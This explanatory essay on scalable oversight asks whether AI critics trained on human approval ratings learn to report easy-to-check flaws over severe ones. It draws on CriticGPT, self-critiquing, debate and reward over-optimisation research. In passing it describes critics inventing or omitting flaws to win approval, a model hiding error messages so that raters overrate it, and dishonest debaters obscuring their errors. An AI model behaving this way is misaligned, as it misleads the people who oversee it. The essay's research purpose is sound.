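# Do AI critics trained on human ratings favour flaws that are easy to understand over flaws that matter?

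## How critics learn from human ratings, and what could go wrong

An AI critic is a language model that takes a question and an answer, such as a summary, a proof or computer code, and writes a critique that describes one or more claimed flaws in the answer in ordinary prose. Developers use critics to help people judge the work of other AI models, and often train a critic by rewarding the critiques that people rate as helpful. People tend to give high ratings to critiques they can follow and check, so a critic trained on those ratings may learn to report flaws that are easy to understand and leave out worse ones that are hard to explain. No published experiment seems to have isolated this effect, so the evidence for and against it comes from research done for other purposes.

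### Why developers build critics

Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers from a model and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that, because nobody can easily spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, a model may learn to produce work that looks right but contains mistakes people overlook. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described the same problem in ChatGPT, whose errors became subtler and harder for the people hired to rate its answers to see as it grew more accurate.

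The volume of AI output has since made matters worse. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to take the first figure with some salt.)

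A critic is supposed to show people flaws they would otherwise miss. It is a form of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help humans supervise AI, and it assumes that confirming a flaw someone else has pointed out takes less skill than finding the flaw or doing the work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested a version of this assumption on eight models, using a much stronger model's judgments as the ground truth. The eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, but the stronger model agreed with 88% to 96% of the verdicts in their critiques. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lowest-scoring model, agreement was 95%.

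That result is encouraging for critics on average, but the overall figure would still look excellent if the few failures fell mostly on the most serious and complex flaws. The arbiter in that test was also a powerful model, whereas the raters who train critics are people with limited time.

### The training loop

The details differ from project to project, but the usual procedure has four steps.

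1. The developers collect questions and answers, and have the critic write several different critiques of each answer.
2. People read the critiques and give each an approval rating, which is a judgement, made by reading it, of how helpful or good the critique is. They often see several critiques of one answer side by side, because people rate more consistently when they compare.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
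4. The developers then adjust the critic so that its critiques earn higher scores from the reward model. Alternatively, they have the critic write many critiques and keep the one with the highest score.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used both forms of the last step to build CriticGPT, which critiques code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained their summary critics by imitation and used a predicted helpfulness score only to choose among finished critiques.

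A reward model gives each critique a single number. When the human data consist of comparisons, developers commonly fit these numbers so that the gap between two scores predicts which critique a person will prefer:

P(critique 1 preferred to critique 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two critiques' scores. The formula predicts an even split among raters when the scores are equal, and predicts that about 73% will prefer the higher-scoring critique when it leads by one point. The formula uses only the scores, so it has no separate term for the harm a flaw would do if it stayed in the work. That harm affects a score only to the extent that the raters perceived it, or that the reward model has learnt to associate certain kinds of critique with their approval.

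Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of new critiques without a person reading them. Careless mistakes by individual raters tend to cancel out over a large data set, but a tendency that most raters share becomes part of what the model rewards. Because step 4 is a search for critiques that score highly, it favours critiques that fit that tendency.

McAleese and colleagues note that, with ordinary ratings, raters may struggle to confirm a critique that makes an obscure claim, and may also struggle to notice an important problem that the critique leaves out. A critic may therefore get little credit for reporting a serious flaw that is hard to understand, and may be able to omit it without being marked down. To reduce this risk, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in much of the code, so that raters would know of at least one problem the critique should mention.

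### Severity and legibility

The severity of a flaw is how much harm it does if it is left in place. Saunders and colleagues had raters score severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each step meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. Legibility is how easily a given reader can understand a claimed flaw and check that it is real. The word comes from work on solutions to problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and measures it by how accurately people judge solutions when short of time.

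Legibility does not guarantee quality. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a scoring guide for the written reasoning of AI models, rates legibility by how well a person can follow the reasoning, regardless of how good it is. Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) accounts for this by testing whether a weaker model can continue a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. Similarly, a database engineer may easily understand a claim about database locking that a competent programmer who does not work on databases would struggle to follow.

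To see how the two properties combine, suppose a critic reviews the code of a website that sells theatre tickets, and the code has four flaws.

| | Easy to understand and check | Hard to understand and check |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | A variable called "total_price" holds the price before tax. | A class inherits from its two parent classes in an order that specialists discourage, though the program behaves the same either way. |
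| **Great harm** | The code divides by the number of tickets in the basket, so an empty basket crashes the checkout page. | One file checks that a seat is free, a second takes the payment and a third marks the seat as sold. If two buyers click within a few thousandths of a second of each other, both pay for the same seat. |

A rater can confirm the misleading name at a glance and the crash in a minute. To confirm the double sale, the rater must read three files, work out the order in which their steps can run, and check that no safeguard elsewhere prevents it. A busy rater who gives up halfway cannot tell this fault from the harmless point about parent classes, or from a fault the critic made up, because all three look like confident technical prose about something obscure.

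Real timing faults can be this serious and this awkward to describe. In October 2025, one disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud computing business for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to an unlikely interaction between two copies of a program that updates network addresses. One copy checked that its set of addresses was newer than the one in place, but was then unusually delayed. By the time it applied its set, the check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer set with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the service with no addresses. The company had to explain how the system was built before it could explain the fault. A critic that had found the fault beforehand would have needed the same long explanation, without an outage to persuade the reader that it was worth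 their time.

Severe flaws are not always obscure, as the crash in the example shows, but in practice they may well tend to be more obscure than minor ones. In the human reviews of scientific papers that *PRISM* (2026) analyses, complaints about clarity, presentation and reproducibility make up 1.5% of the critical flaws and 27.2% of the minor ones. These figures are only suggestive, because not all such complaints are easy to check, but they give some reason to think that a critic that comes to favour surface flaws will also favour less important ones.

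Training can make a model's solutions more often correct but less legible, or the reverse. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became hard for hurried people to evaluate. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, legibility improved, but the model got fewer problems right than the one trained for correctness alone. They call this loss the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid it by leaving the problem-solving model alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into checkable form. These experiments concern solutions, which are a different kind of text from critiques. A critic can also avoid a flaw that is awkward to explain by discussing another one, an option that a solver lacks.

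### What the bias is, and what it is not

Legibility bias is a critic's tendency to report more legible flaws instead of more severe ones. On the ticket website, a biased critic would report the misleading name, and perhaps the crash, but omit the double sale. This counts as bias only if the critic could have detected the double sale. Flaws that are hard to explain are usually also hard to find, so a critic that misses them may lack the ability to find them. The question in the title adds the claim that training on human ratings creates the bias or makes it worse.

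Some preference for legible flaws is perfectly sensible, since a reader's time has a price. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI and give a formula for the worth of one of its comments:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The first term is the probability that the comment is right, multiplied by the harm it would prevent. The formula then subtracts the effort of checking the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm. A critic should therefore leave out a trivial flaw that takes an afternoon to confirm, but report one that lets a booking system sell the same seat twice, even if it takes just as long to check. The critic is biased towards easily understood flaws if a comment is penalised for being difficult by more than the effort of checking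 it justifies.

Legibility bias is easy to confuse with reporting flaws that are not there. Two standard measures, precision and recall, help to distinguish them. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If a program has ten real flaws and a critic reports five, of which four are real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Both figures are the same whether those four are the worst flaws in the program or the most trivial. A critic could therefore have perfect precision and a severe legibility bias. Becoming more biased could even improve its precision, because easily checked claims are also the safest for a critic to make.

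Nitpicking is closer to this bias. A nitpick is a true but unimportant criticism, and a critic that reports nitpicks in place of serious faults it could have reported may well be showing the bias. But a critique that reports the double sale and adds three quibbles about spelling wastes the reader's time without hiding anything. A critic can also be biased without nitpicking. If it reports the crash and omits the double sale, and the double sale would do more damage, it has favoured the flaw that is easier to understand over the one that matters more, even though a crash is also serious.

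Raters may also prefer long critiques because they look thorough, and a longer list of claims is more likely to include any particular flaw. A preference for length alone would lead a critic to report more flaws of every kind, including obscure ones. Legibility bias instead changes which flaws the critic reports for a given number of claims, so a fair comparison has to hold that number constant.

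### What would count as evidence

A direct test would use work with known flaws. Independent experts would grade each flaw for severity and, separately, for how easily the intended raters could understand it. Researchers would then train one copy of a critic on approval ratings and another on whether it found the known flaws. They would also ask each copy pointed questions, such as whether two buyers can pay for the same seat, to learn what it could detect when prompted. If the approval-trained copy could still detect the severe, obscure flaws but reported them less often than the other copy, and reported less severe ones instead, that would be strong evidence for the bias. The results would count against the hypothesis if both copies reported the same mix, or if the approval-trained copy could no longer detect such flaws at all.

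The pointed questions matter because models sometimes notice a fault and don't report it. *RPCBench* (2026), a test in which users ask for recommendations based on faulty premises, compared the private reasoning of seven models with their final answers. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified the fault, the answer did not mention it. The rate ranged from 12% to 73% depending on the type of fault. A model's failure to mention a fault is therefore poor evidence that it didn't notice it, though these results don't show that human ratings caused the omissions.

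Weaker evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less likely. Finding that people approve of clear critiques whether or not they are correct would support it, while finding that raters give full credit to sound criticisms they can barely follow would count against it. Low recall on severe bugs is, by itself, little evidence either way.

The evidence comes from experiments in training critics of summaries and code, controlled studies of human raters and AI judges, and records of automatic code reviewers in daily use. Tests with known flaws check critics without relying on a reader's approval, and other studies reward critics for what their critiques lead to. An experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests why the choice of reward might matter. A model learnt reasonably well to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when its reward depended on its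 own verdict, but made slow progress when it had to convince a judge.

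## What theory predicts when raters can check only some flaws

A rater who cannot confirm a claimed flaw has to guess whether it is real. The critic's reward then depends on how convincing the claim is as well as on how much harm the flaw would do. The model below illustrates how a convincing claim about a minor flaw can get a higher reward than a less convincing claim about a serious one. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study.

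### A small model of the reward

Suppose a rater reads one claimed flaw and finds it convincing with probability k. A convinced rater gives credit equal to the severity s that they perceive. An unconvinced rater takes the claim for a false flaw and deducts a penalty c. The critic's expected reward is

R = k × s − (1 − k) × c

A critic could make three claims about the ticket website's code. The claims about the double sale and the misleading variable name are true. The critic has made up the third, a bug in how the site applies discounts. The penalty is 2.

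| Claim | Perceived severity (s) | Chance of convincing the rater (k) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buyers can pay for the same seat (true) | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 |
| The name "total_price" is misleading (true) | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8 |
| A discount code can push the price below zero (false) | 6 | 0.60 | 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8 |

A critic that can make only one comment gets the most reward for inventing the discount bug. If it makes only true claims, it gets the most for criticising the variable name. Reporting the double sale gets the least reward, even though that flaw is five times as severe as the variable name. It gets more reward than the variable name only when k exceeds about 0.32, and more than the invented bug only when k exceeds 0.4.

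A 60% chance that a made-up claim will be believed is plausible for code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a reviewer who doesn't run the code will readily believe a made-up account of what it does, whereas a made-up rule for a puzzle soon fails if there are several worked examples to test it on.

Critiques usually list several flaws, so a critic can include both the double sale and the variable name. At a reward of 0.4, the double sale would still be worth adding. But suppose each comment lowers the critic's reward by 0.5, perhaps because raters dislike long critiques. The double sale now brings −0.1, so the critic does better to leave it out, while the variable name still brings 1.3 and the invented bug 2.3. In general, if each comment lowers the reward by m, a claim is worth making only if k is greater than (c + m) / (s + c). For the double sale, that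 threshold is about 0.21, just above the critic's 0.20 chance of convincing the rater.

In this model, raising the penalty for false flaws is a poor remedy for a critic that reports too many of them. Each extra point of penalty lowers a claim's expected reward by 1 − k, which is 0.8 for the double sale, 0.4 for the invented bug and only 0.05 for the variable name. Even with no cost per comment, the double sale stops being worth reporting once the penalty passes 2.5, whereas the invented bug remains worth reporting until the penalty reaches 9. At a penalty of 10, only the claim about the variable name is still worth making, so the critic's precision would be perfect.

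The bias arises because raters penalise claims that seem false, including true claims that are hard to check. A rater who could check everything would be convinced by every true claim and no false one, so the rewards would be 10 for the double sale, 2 for the variable name and −2 for the invented flaw. Telling raters about some flaws in advance, as McAleese and colleagues did, moves the rewards for those flaws towards these values. The bias also disappears if all claims are equally convincing, because the reward then rises with severity alone. A large enough difference in severity can also overcome the bias. For example, a flaw of severity 20 would earn 2.4 even with a k of 0.2, comfortably more than the variable name.

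The formula also rewards clearer explanations, especially of severe flaws. If a critic explains a flaw well enough to raise k by 0.1, it gains 1.2 points for the double sale but only 0.4 for the name. A critic might learn to set out the two buyers' actions in a timetable, so that the rater can see both of them pass the check before either has paid. If that lifted k above 0.32, the double sale would earn more reward than the name. But the reward can only reinforce what the critic has tried, so this depends on the critic producing such an explanation during training, whereas a remark about a variable name earns 1.8 points at the first attempt.

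The model also makes the crude assumption that k is independent of severity. Raters may look harder at an alarming claim, which would help the double sale, or demand more proof, which would hurt it.

### Why more ratings and more training may not help

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about raters who see only part of what a model did. They assumed that raters fill in the rest from their own beliefs and rate the model accordingly. Training then favours whatever looks best given those beliefs, and collecting more ratings of the same kind does not fix this, even in unlimited numbers.

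Lang and colleagues show that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. One is "deceptive inflation", in which the model earns higher ratings than the best behaviour would, while raters overestimate its results by more. In their example, a model installing software hides the error messages, and a trusting rater assumes that all went well. The other is "overjustification", in which raters underestimate the model less but the actual results are worse. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did in the past week, leaving no time to plan the next.

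Both faults have counterparts on the ticket website. A critic that reports the invented discount bug inflates the rater's opinion of its work. A critic that reports the variable name instead of the double sale replaces a flaw the rater would have badly undervalued with one they can value correctly, which makes the critique less useful. Strictly, the theorem concerns events that raters cannot see, and they can see the whole critique. But raters also have to guess the value of a critique they cannot follow, so the reasoning seems to apply here too.

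Training can sometimes avoid this problem if the learning algorithm is given a correct account of what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong, and the algorithm found the best behaviour in three of them. To do the same for a critic, developers would need to know how often raters disbelieve true claims of each kind, and they could learn this only by having someone else establish which claims are true.

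An extreme case is a reward that omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if optimisation converges under such a reward, the omitted quantity ends up at its minimum, because all the resources it used have gone to quantities the reward includes. The scarce resource in a critique is the reader's attention, so if raters never gave credit for timing faults, a fully optimised critic would not mention them.

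Real raters are rarely so blind, and how much a partial bias matters depends on how hard the developers optimise. If a critic makes one comment at a time and chooses each of the three claims equally often, the double sale appears in a third of its critiques. Suppose the developers have it write four critiques and keep the one with the highest expected reward. Because the double sale earns a point or two less than the other claims, it appears in the chosen critique only when all four mention it, which happens one time in 81. This selection nearly eliminates mentions of the double sale without any retraining.

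A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong enough search finds outputs where the two differ. This problem is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As training moved a model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the learned reward model's score kept rising.

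Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much the amount of rating data matters. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the ceiling by about 41%.

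In these experiments, the gold model both supplies the comparisons and defines what counts as good, so its ratings are correct by definition. The only error comes from the reward model's predictions of those ratings. But people who rate an AI critic's output can be wrong about which critique is better, and more comparisons would only make the reward model better at predicting their mistakes.

### Flaws that no rater can recognise

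Saunders and colleagues explain the appeal of critiques with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a person is a computer with limited time. The problems a person can solve unaided correspond to the class P, and a model trained to imitate people can solve only these. The problems whose solutions a person can check, even if they could not find them, correspond to the class NP, and a model trained on people's evaluations can solve these too.

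Critiques extend the range again. The person no longer has to check the whole answer, only the objections to it, and an answer passes if there is no objection that the person would recognise as valid:

there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, the person who checks C against A rejects it.

Adding critiques of critiques gives a further level, and so on up what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

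The argument is weakest where it relies on the rater to recognise a valid objection. In the theory, the checker can always follow a valid objection within its time limit, by the definition of the class, but nothing guarantees that a human rater can. If the rater cannot tell that the warning about the double sale is valid, the ticket code passes the test, even when a critic has found the fault and described it accurately.

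*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* turns this idea into a working procedure. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces an objection that a checker with a fixed budget upholds, so, as the paper acknowledges, a pass doesn't prove that the answer is right. The procedure works best where errors leave what the paper calls a witness, which is evidence that someone can check by reading a short excerpt, such as a failing test or a counterexample to a step in a proof. The evidence for the double sale, by contrast, is spread over three files.

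The procedure lets human checkers declare an objection unresolved, which removes it from the scoring. A critic therefore neither gains nor loses by making a claim that nobody can settle. Critics can also object that an answer is too obscure to check. On the ticket website, a critic could point out that nothing in the code shows what stops two people from buying the same seat. That is easier to confirm than the fault itself, and it leaves the programmer to supply the explanation.

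Theory also gives some reason to think that a skilled critic could make almost any flaw easy to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from the ones it depends on. The judge needs to look only at that step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits of information, including the bits that say where to look. However, the proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability, who would always be able to find the faulty step.

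Real critics may be unable to locate a flaw even when they know there is one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, and therefore that the argument contained a mistake, but could not find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

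They illustrate it with a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors and offers two supporting statements, that none of its factors is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. At least one of the statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which nobody can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might recognise this trick, but the dishonest arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell from honest ones.

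Raters cannot solve this problem by crediting the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same of any long and correct argument. In such cases the low k is reasonable. It also means that a critic may fail to report a serious flaw for either of two reasons. It may have located the flaw but learnt that raters do not reward reporting it, which is legibility bias. Or it may recognise that the answer is bad but be unable to say why, so it has no specific flaw to report and better incentives will not produce one. Saunders and colleagues, who also measured this gap between detecting and explaining flaws, compare it to how people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog.

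Human experts are often in a similar position. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of far more than they could prove step by step to a layperson, because much of what they know comes from experience. A database engineer may have good reason to distrust code that resembles code that has failed before, but the resemblance is little help to a rater who wants to see the bug.

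*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem by having the critic estimate how likely each part of an argument is to be right, rather than find the exact fault. The other side must then show that one of the estimates is wrong. In code review, the critic would say which parts look risky, and the programmer would have to provide tests for them. The method protects against arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, but it also rejects some correct arguments that would fail if any of many uncertain steps were slightly off.

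Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* why such arguments are troublesome. Suppose that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and that an AI system counts two thirds of them as sound and supportive. If the claim is in fact false, at least a quarter of the papers counted in its favour must be unsound or fail to support it. Someone who checks eleven of the counted papers at random has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one. If the system instead counts 50 papers out of 99 in the claim's favour, a single bad one would overturn the result, so the critic may have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the critic can win just by showing that an argument is this fragile. They also prove that no other rules can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgement works.

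Software is often fragile in the same way. The ticket website can have thousands of correct lines and still sell a seat twice because of one gap between two steps, and random checks are unlikely to find it.

### Why some weight on legibility is right

Trębacz and colleagues treated the reader's effort as a downside. They also let their code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass safeguards that are slow or noisy. They add that even a true comment can do more harm than good, such as one pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

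Their formula for the worth of a comment looks much like the illustrative model of approval, but almost every term means something different.

| | Expected approval (illustrative model) | Worth of a comment (Trębacz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | The chance that the rater finds the claim convincing | The chance that the claim is correct |
| **Gain** | The severity that a convinced rater perceives | The harm that a correct comment saves |
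| **Effort of checking** | No term of its own, but a claim that is hard to check is less convincing | A cost, subtracted once |
| **Loss** | A penalty whenever the claim seems false | The damage done when the claim is false |

Suppose the reader spends 3 units of effort checking the double sale, 0.1 checking the variable name and 1 checking the invented bug, and a false alarm does 2 units of damage. The double sale is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, the name 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and the invented bug −1 − 2 = −3. This order is the reverse of the one under approval ratings.

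If v is the cost of checking and P is the probability that the claim is correct, and if the two formulas use the same values for severity and for false alarms, then

approval − worth = (k − P) × (s + c) + v

For the double sale, the difference is −6.6. The gap between k (0.2) and P (1) contributes −9.6, and checking time contributes +3 because the approval model does not deduct it separately. An approval rating therefore undervalues a hard-to-check claim when the chance that raters believe it is much lower than the chance that it is true. If raters believed claims exactly as often as they were correct, approval ratings would, if anything, overvalue claims that take a long time to check.

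A critic may also be unsure whether a flaw is real. If it is only 50% confident about the double sale, the comment is worth 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, less than the remark about the variable name. Below about 42% confidence, it is better not to mention the double sale. A critic that leaves out obscure flaws may therefore be making a sensible allowance for its own mistakes. To show that it is biased, one would need to know how often its obscure claims are right.

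The case for legibility can be even stronger, because the formula assumes that a reader who checks a comment will learn the truth. If the reader stays unconvinced four times out of five and does nothing, reporting the double sale prevents an average harm of only 2, while the effort of checking still counts as 3. For that reader, the comment about the variable name really is more useful.

But this defence works only if the raters resemble the people who will use the critic. A database engineer who would accept the warning nine times out of ten gains 9 − 3 = 6 from it, even if it did not impress the raters. The critic's purpose also matters. Trębacz and colleagues say that automatic checks used to train code-writing models should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive, whereas a reviewer that works with people should prioritise earning their trust. They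 therefore train the two separately.

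## Critics of summaries: what labelled helpfulness selected

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiment in which people labelled critiques as helpful or not and a model learnt to predict their labels. Their critics were from the GPT-3 era and wrote noticeably less helpful critiques than people did, so the experiment is a poor guide to how capable critics are today. But the paper describes in detail which critiques the predicted labels favoured, and compares the flaws a model could detect with those it could explain.

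The critics worked on summaries of what a passage says about one topic. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. In one example, the model had to summarise a story's setting and described a medieval kingdom, but the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

### Training by imitation

OpenAI's contractors, called labellers in the paper, wrote summaries, critiques of the model's summaries, and revisions. They also read eight to sixteen model-written critiques of each summary and marked each critique as helpful or not. OpenAI then trained a single model to imitate the labellers on all these tasks. For summaries, the training data included about 15,000 written critiques and 42,000 helpfulness labels. Training one model on every task was meant to ensure that it could recognise any mistake when critiquing summaries that it could recognise when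 writing them.

Without the reinforcement learning that McAleese and colleagues later used for code, the labellers' approval had little influence on how the critic wrote. It mattered mainly for sorting and choosing finished critiques, which the researchers did by a helpfulness score:

helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Here P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels. A score of 0.9 means that the model assigns a high probability to a labeller calling the critique helpful. It doesn't measure how much the critique would help. Severity had some effect on the labels, because labellers could reject a quibble as unhelpful, but a spelling correction that they accepted got the same "yes" as a critique that found a fatal error.

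In the illustrative model of the ticket website, a yes/no label amounts to giving every flaw a severity of 1 and setting the penalty to zero, which leaves R = k. The misleading variable name would then score higher than even the invented discount bug, and the double sale would still score lowest. The labellers also ranked the helpful critiques of each summary. Those rankings could have separated the spelling correction from the fatal error, but the researchers did not use them.

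The written critiques did contain some information about importance, because labellers were told to list flaws roughly from most to least severe. Training a critic to imitate these lists may therefore make it more likely to mention serious flaws, whichever flaws the helpfulness score favours.

### Helping people find flaws

The main experiment tested whether the critic helped people. Labellers read a summary and wrote as many different critiques of it as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores displayed. They could adopt any of these with a click and edit it. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

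Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers might have been accepting bad critiques. To check, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge what the other labellers had found.

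| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques of flaws other than the planted one, per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The increase in planted flaws found is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase in the last row could easily be due to chance. Precision hardly changed, but labellers wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

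An average like this can hide harm in the cases where the assistant is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that in those cases, when raters saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgements, their odds of giving the correct label were about 54% lower than without assistance. When they saw only its overall judgement, the drop was not statistically significant. A detailed explanation may therefore make a false claim more convincing, which matters if critics learn from what convinces people.

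The planted flaws are the best evidence that the critic could help with serious problems. The researchers had asked for severe flaws that would take readers a long time to notice. In one summary, soldiers come to take away a girl's mother, whereas in the story they take her father. Readers can easily miss a flaw like this in a long passage, but once a critique mentions it, they can check it by finding one sentence. The experiment did not test flaws that remain hard to check after someone has pointed them out, such as the double sale.

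Assistance increased the number of flaws found at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor flaws. A critic biased towards easily understood flaws would produce this pattern, but so would an unbiased critic if most flaws in ordinary summaries are minor, or if people working alone already notice the worst ones. The helpfulness score is unlikely to be the cause, because labellers saw all eight critiques, apart from duplicates, and the score only determined their order.

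### What the helpfulness score favoured

In some of the paper's randomly chosen examples, critiques of trivial flaws score highly. One summary explains why the American politician Mike Pompeo wanted a narrower view of human rights, and misspells "principles" as "principals". All five critiques printed with it concern that word. The scores reflected which critiques were correct, with 0.73 and 0.70 for two that supplied the right spelling and less than 0.16 for two that proposed adding a letter. But 0.73 is high for a spelling correction, given that a critique saying only "The answer is incorrect" scored 0.36 on a summary that had missed the main event of a story. The labeller who adopted that critique called the flaw critical and added the missing explanation. The low score makes sense, since the critique gave the reader nothing to check, but it shows that a severe flaw can score lower than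 a trivial one because of how a critic describes it.

Those two scores belong to different summaries, so comparing them is not a fair test. A slightly better test compares two critiques of the same summary that a labeller adopted but gave different severities. The ten random samples that the paper prints from the assistance experiment include five such cases. The more severe critique scored higher in three and lower in two. Five cases are too few to establish a bias, but they also give no sign that the score tracked severity closely.

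Saunders and colleagues took pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and tried to identify the honest one automatically. One method used the model's direct prediction of whether each summary was flawed. The other had the model write several critiques of each summary, and treated the summary whose best critique scored higher for helpfulness as the worse one. The second method improved with more critiques, but levelled off below the first. The researchers suggested that their helpfulness model "may primarily prioritize nit-picky critiques rather than severe ones", and expected a model trained to predict severity to do better.

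This is the paper's clearest statement of the hypothesis, though it is a guess about why a result was disappointing. A score that ignores severity also does especially badly on this test. If an honest summary contains a misspelling and a misleading one contains a falsehood, both may attract a critique that labellers are sure to call helpful, and the score then does not separate the two summaries. The critic could still describe the falsehood well to someone reading the misleading summary.

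An experiment with revisions was more favourable, suggesting that the helpfulness score selected at least some useful critiques. Models rewrote their summaries either directly or in response to one of their own critiques. For the larger models, critiques led to better revisions than direct rewriting did, but only when the researchers chose the critique with the highest helpfulness score out of several. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, although the results were noisy.

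In one example, a summary of a cricket tournament names the host city and the teams. A randomly chosen critique was that it left out the tournament's format, while the highest-scoring of eight critiques was that it should name the winner. Most readers would probably agree that the winner matters more, and its omission is also very easy to check. When the important flaw is also the obvious one, selecting for approval selects a critique that identifies it.

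The revision results are evidence against a severe bias but do not rule out a moderate one, because they measure how often people preferred the revised summary to the original, not how much better it was. Correcting a spelling mistake can win that comparison, just as correcting a falsehood can. Using critiques may also have worked less well than rewriting each summary eight times without one and keeping the version the model rated least flawed.

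The labels were fairly unreliable. When labellers compared two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. If their mistakes were independent, each labeller would be right about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. But labellers who shared a preference for easy flaws would also agree more often, without being right more often. The approach relies on critiques being easier to judge than the work they criticise, and these agreement rates don't support that assumption.

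*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives better support for that assumption. The researchers gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, people were right 66% of the time when answering directly, 83% when critiquing two other people's answers, and 91% when assessing two critiques. Some of the gain came from having more people's work to draw on, since a majority vote among five direct answers reached 82%. Each question also had only one correct option, so people had to recognise which critique was right but never had to decide which of two valid criticisms mattered more.

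### Detecting a poor summary and explaining what is wrong

Saunders and colleagues wanted to find out whether the critic failed to detect flaws or detected them without explaining them. They compared the model as a generator (writing summaries), a discriminator (predicting whether a labeller would find any flaw in a summary) and a critic.

1. The model writes two summaries in response to the same question. Choosing one at random gives the generator's baseline, a win rate of 50%.
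2. The discriminator chooses the summary that it considers less likely to be flawed.
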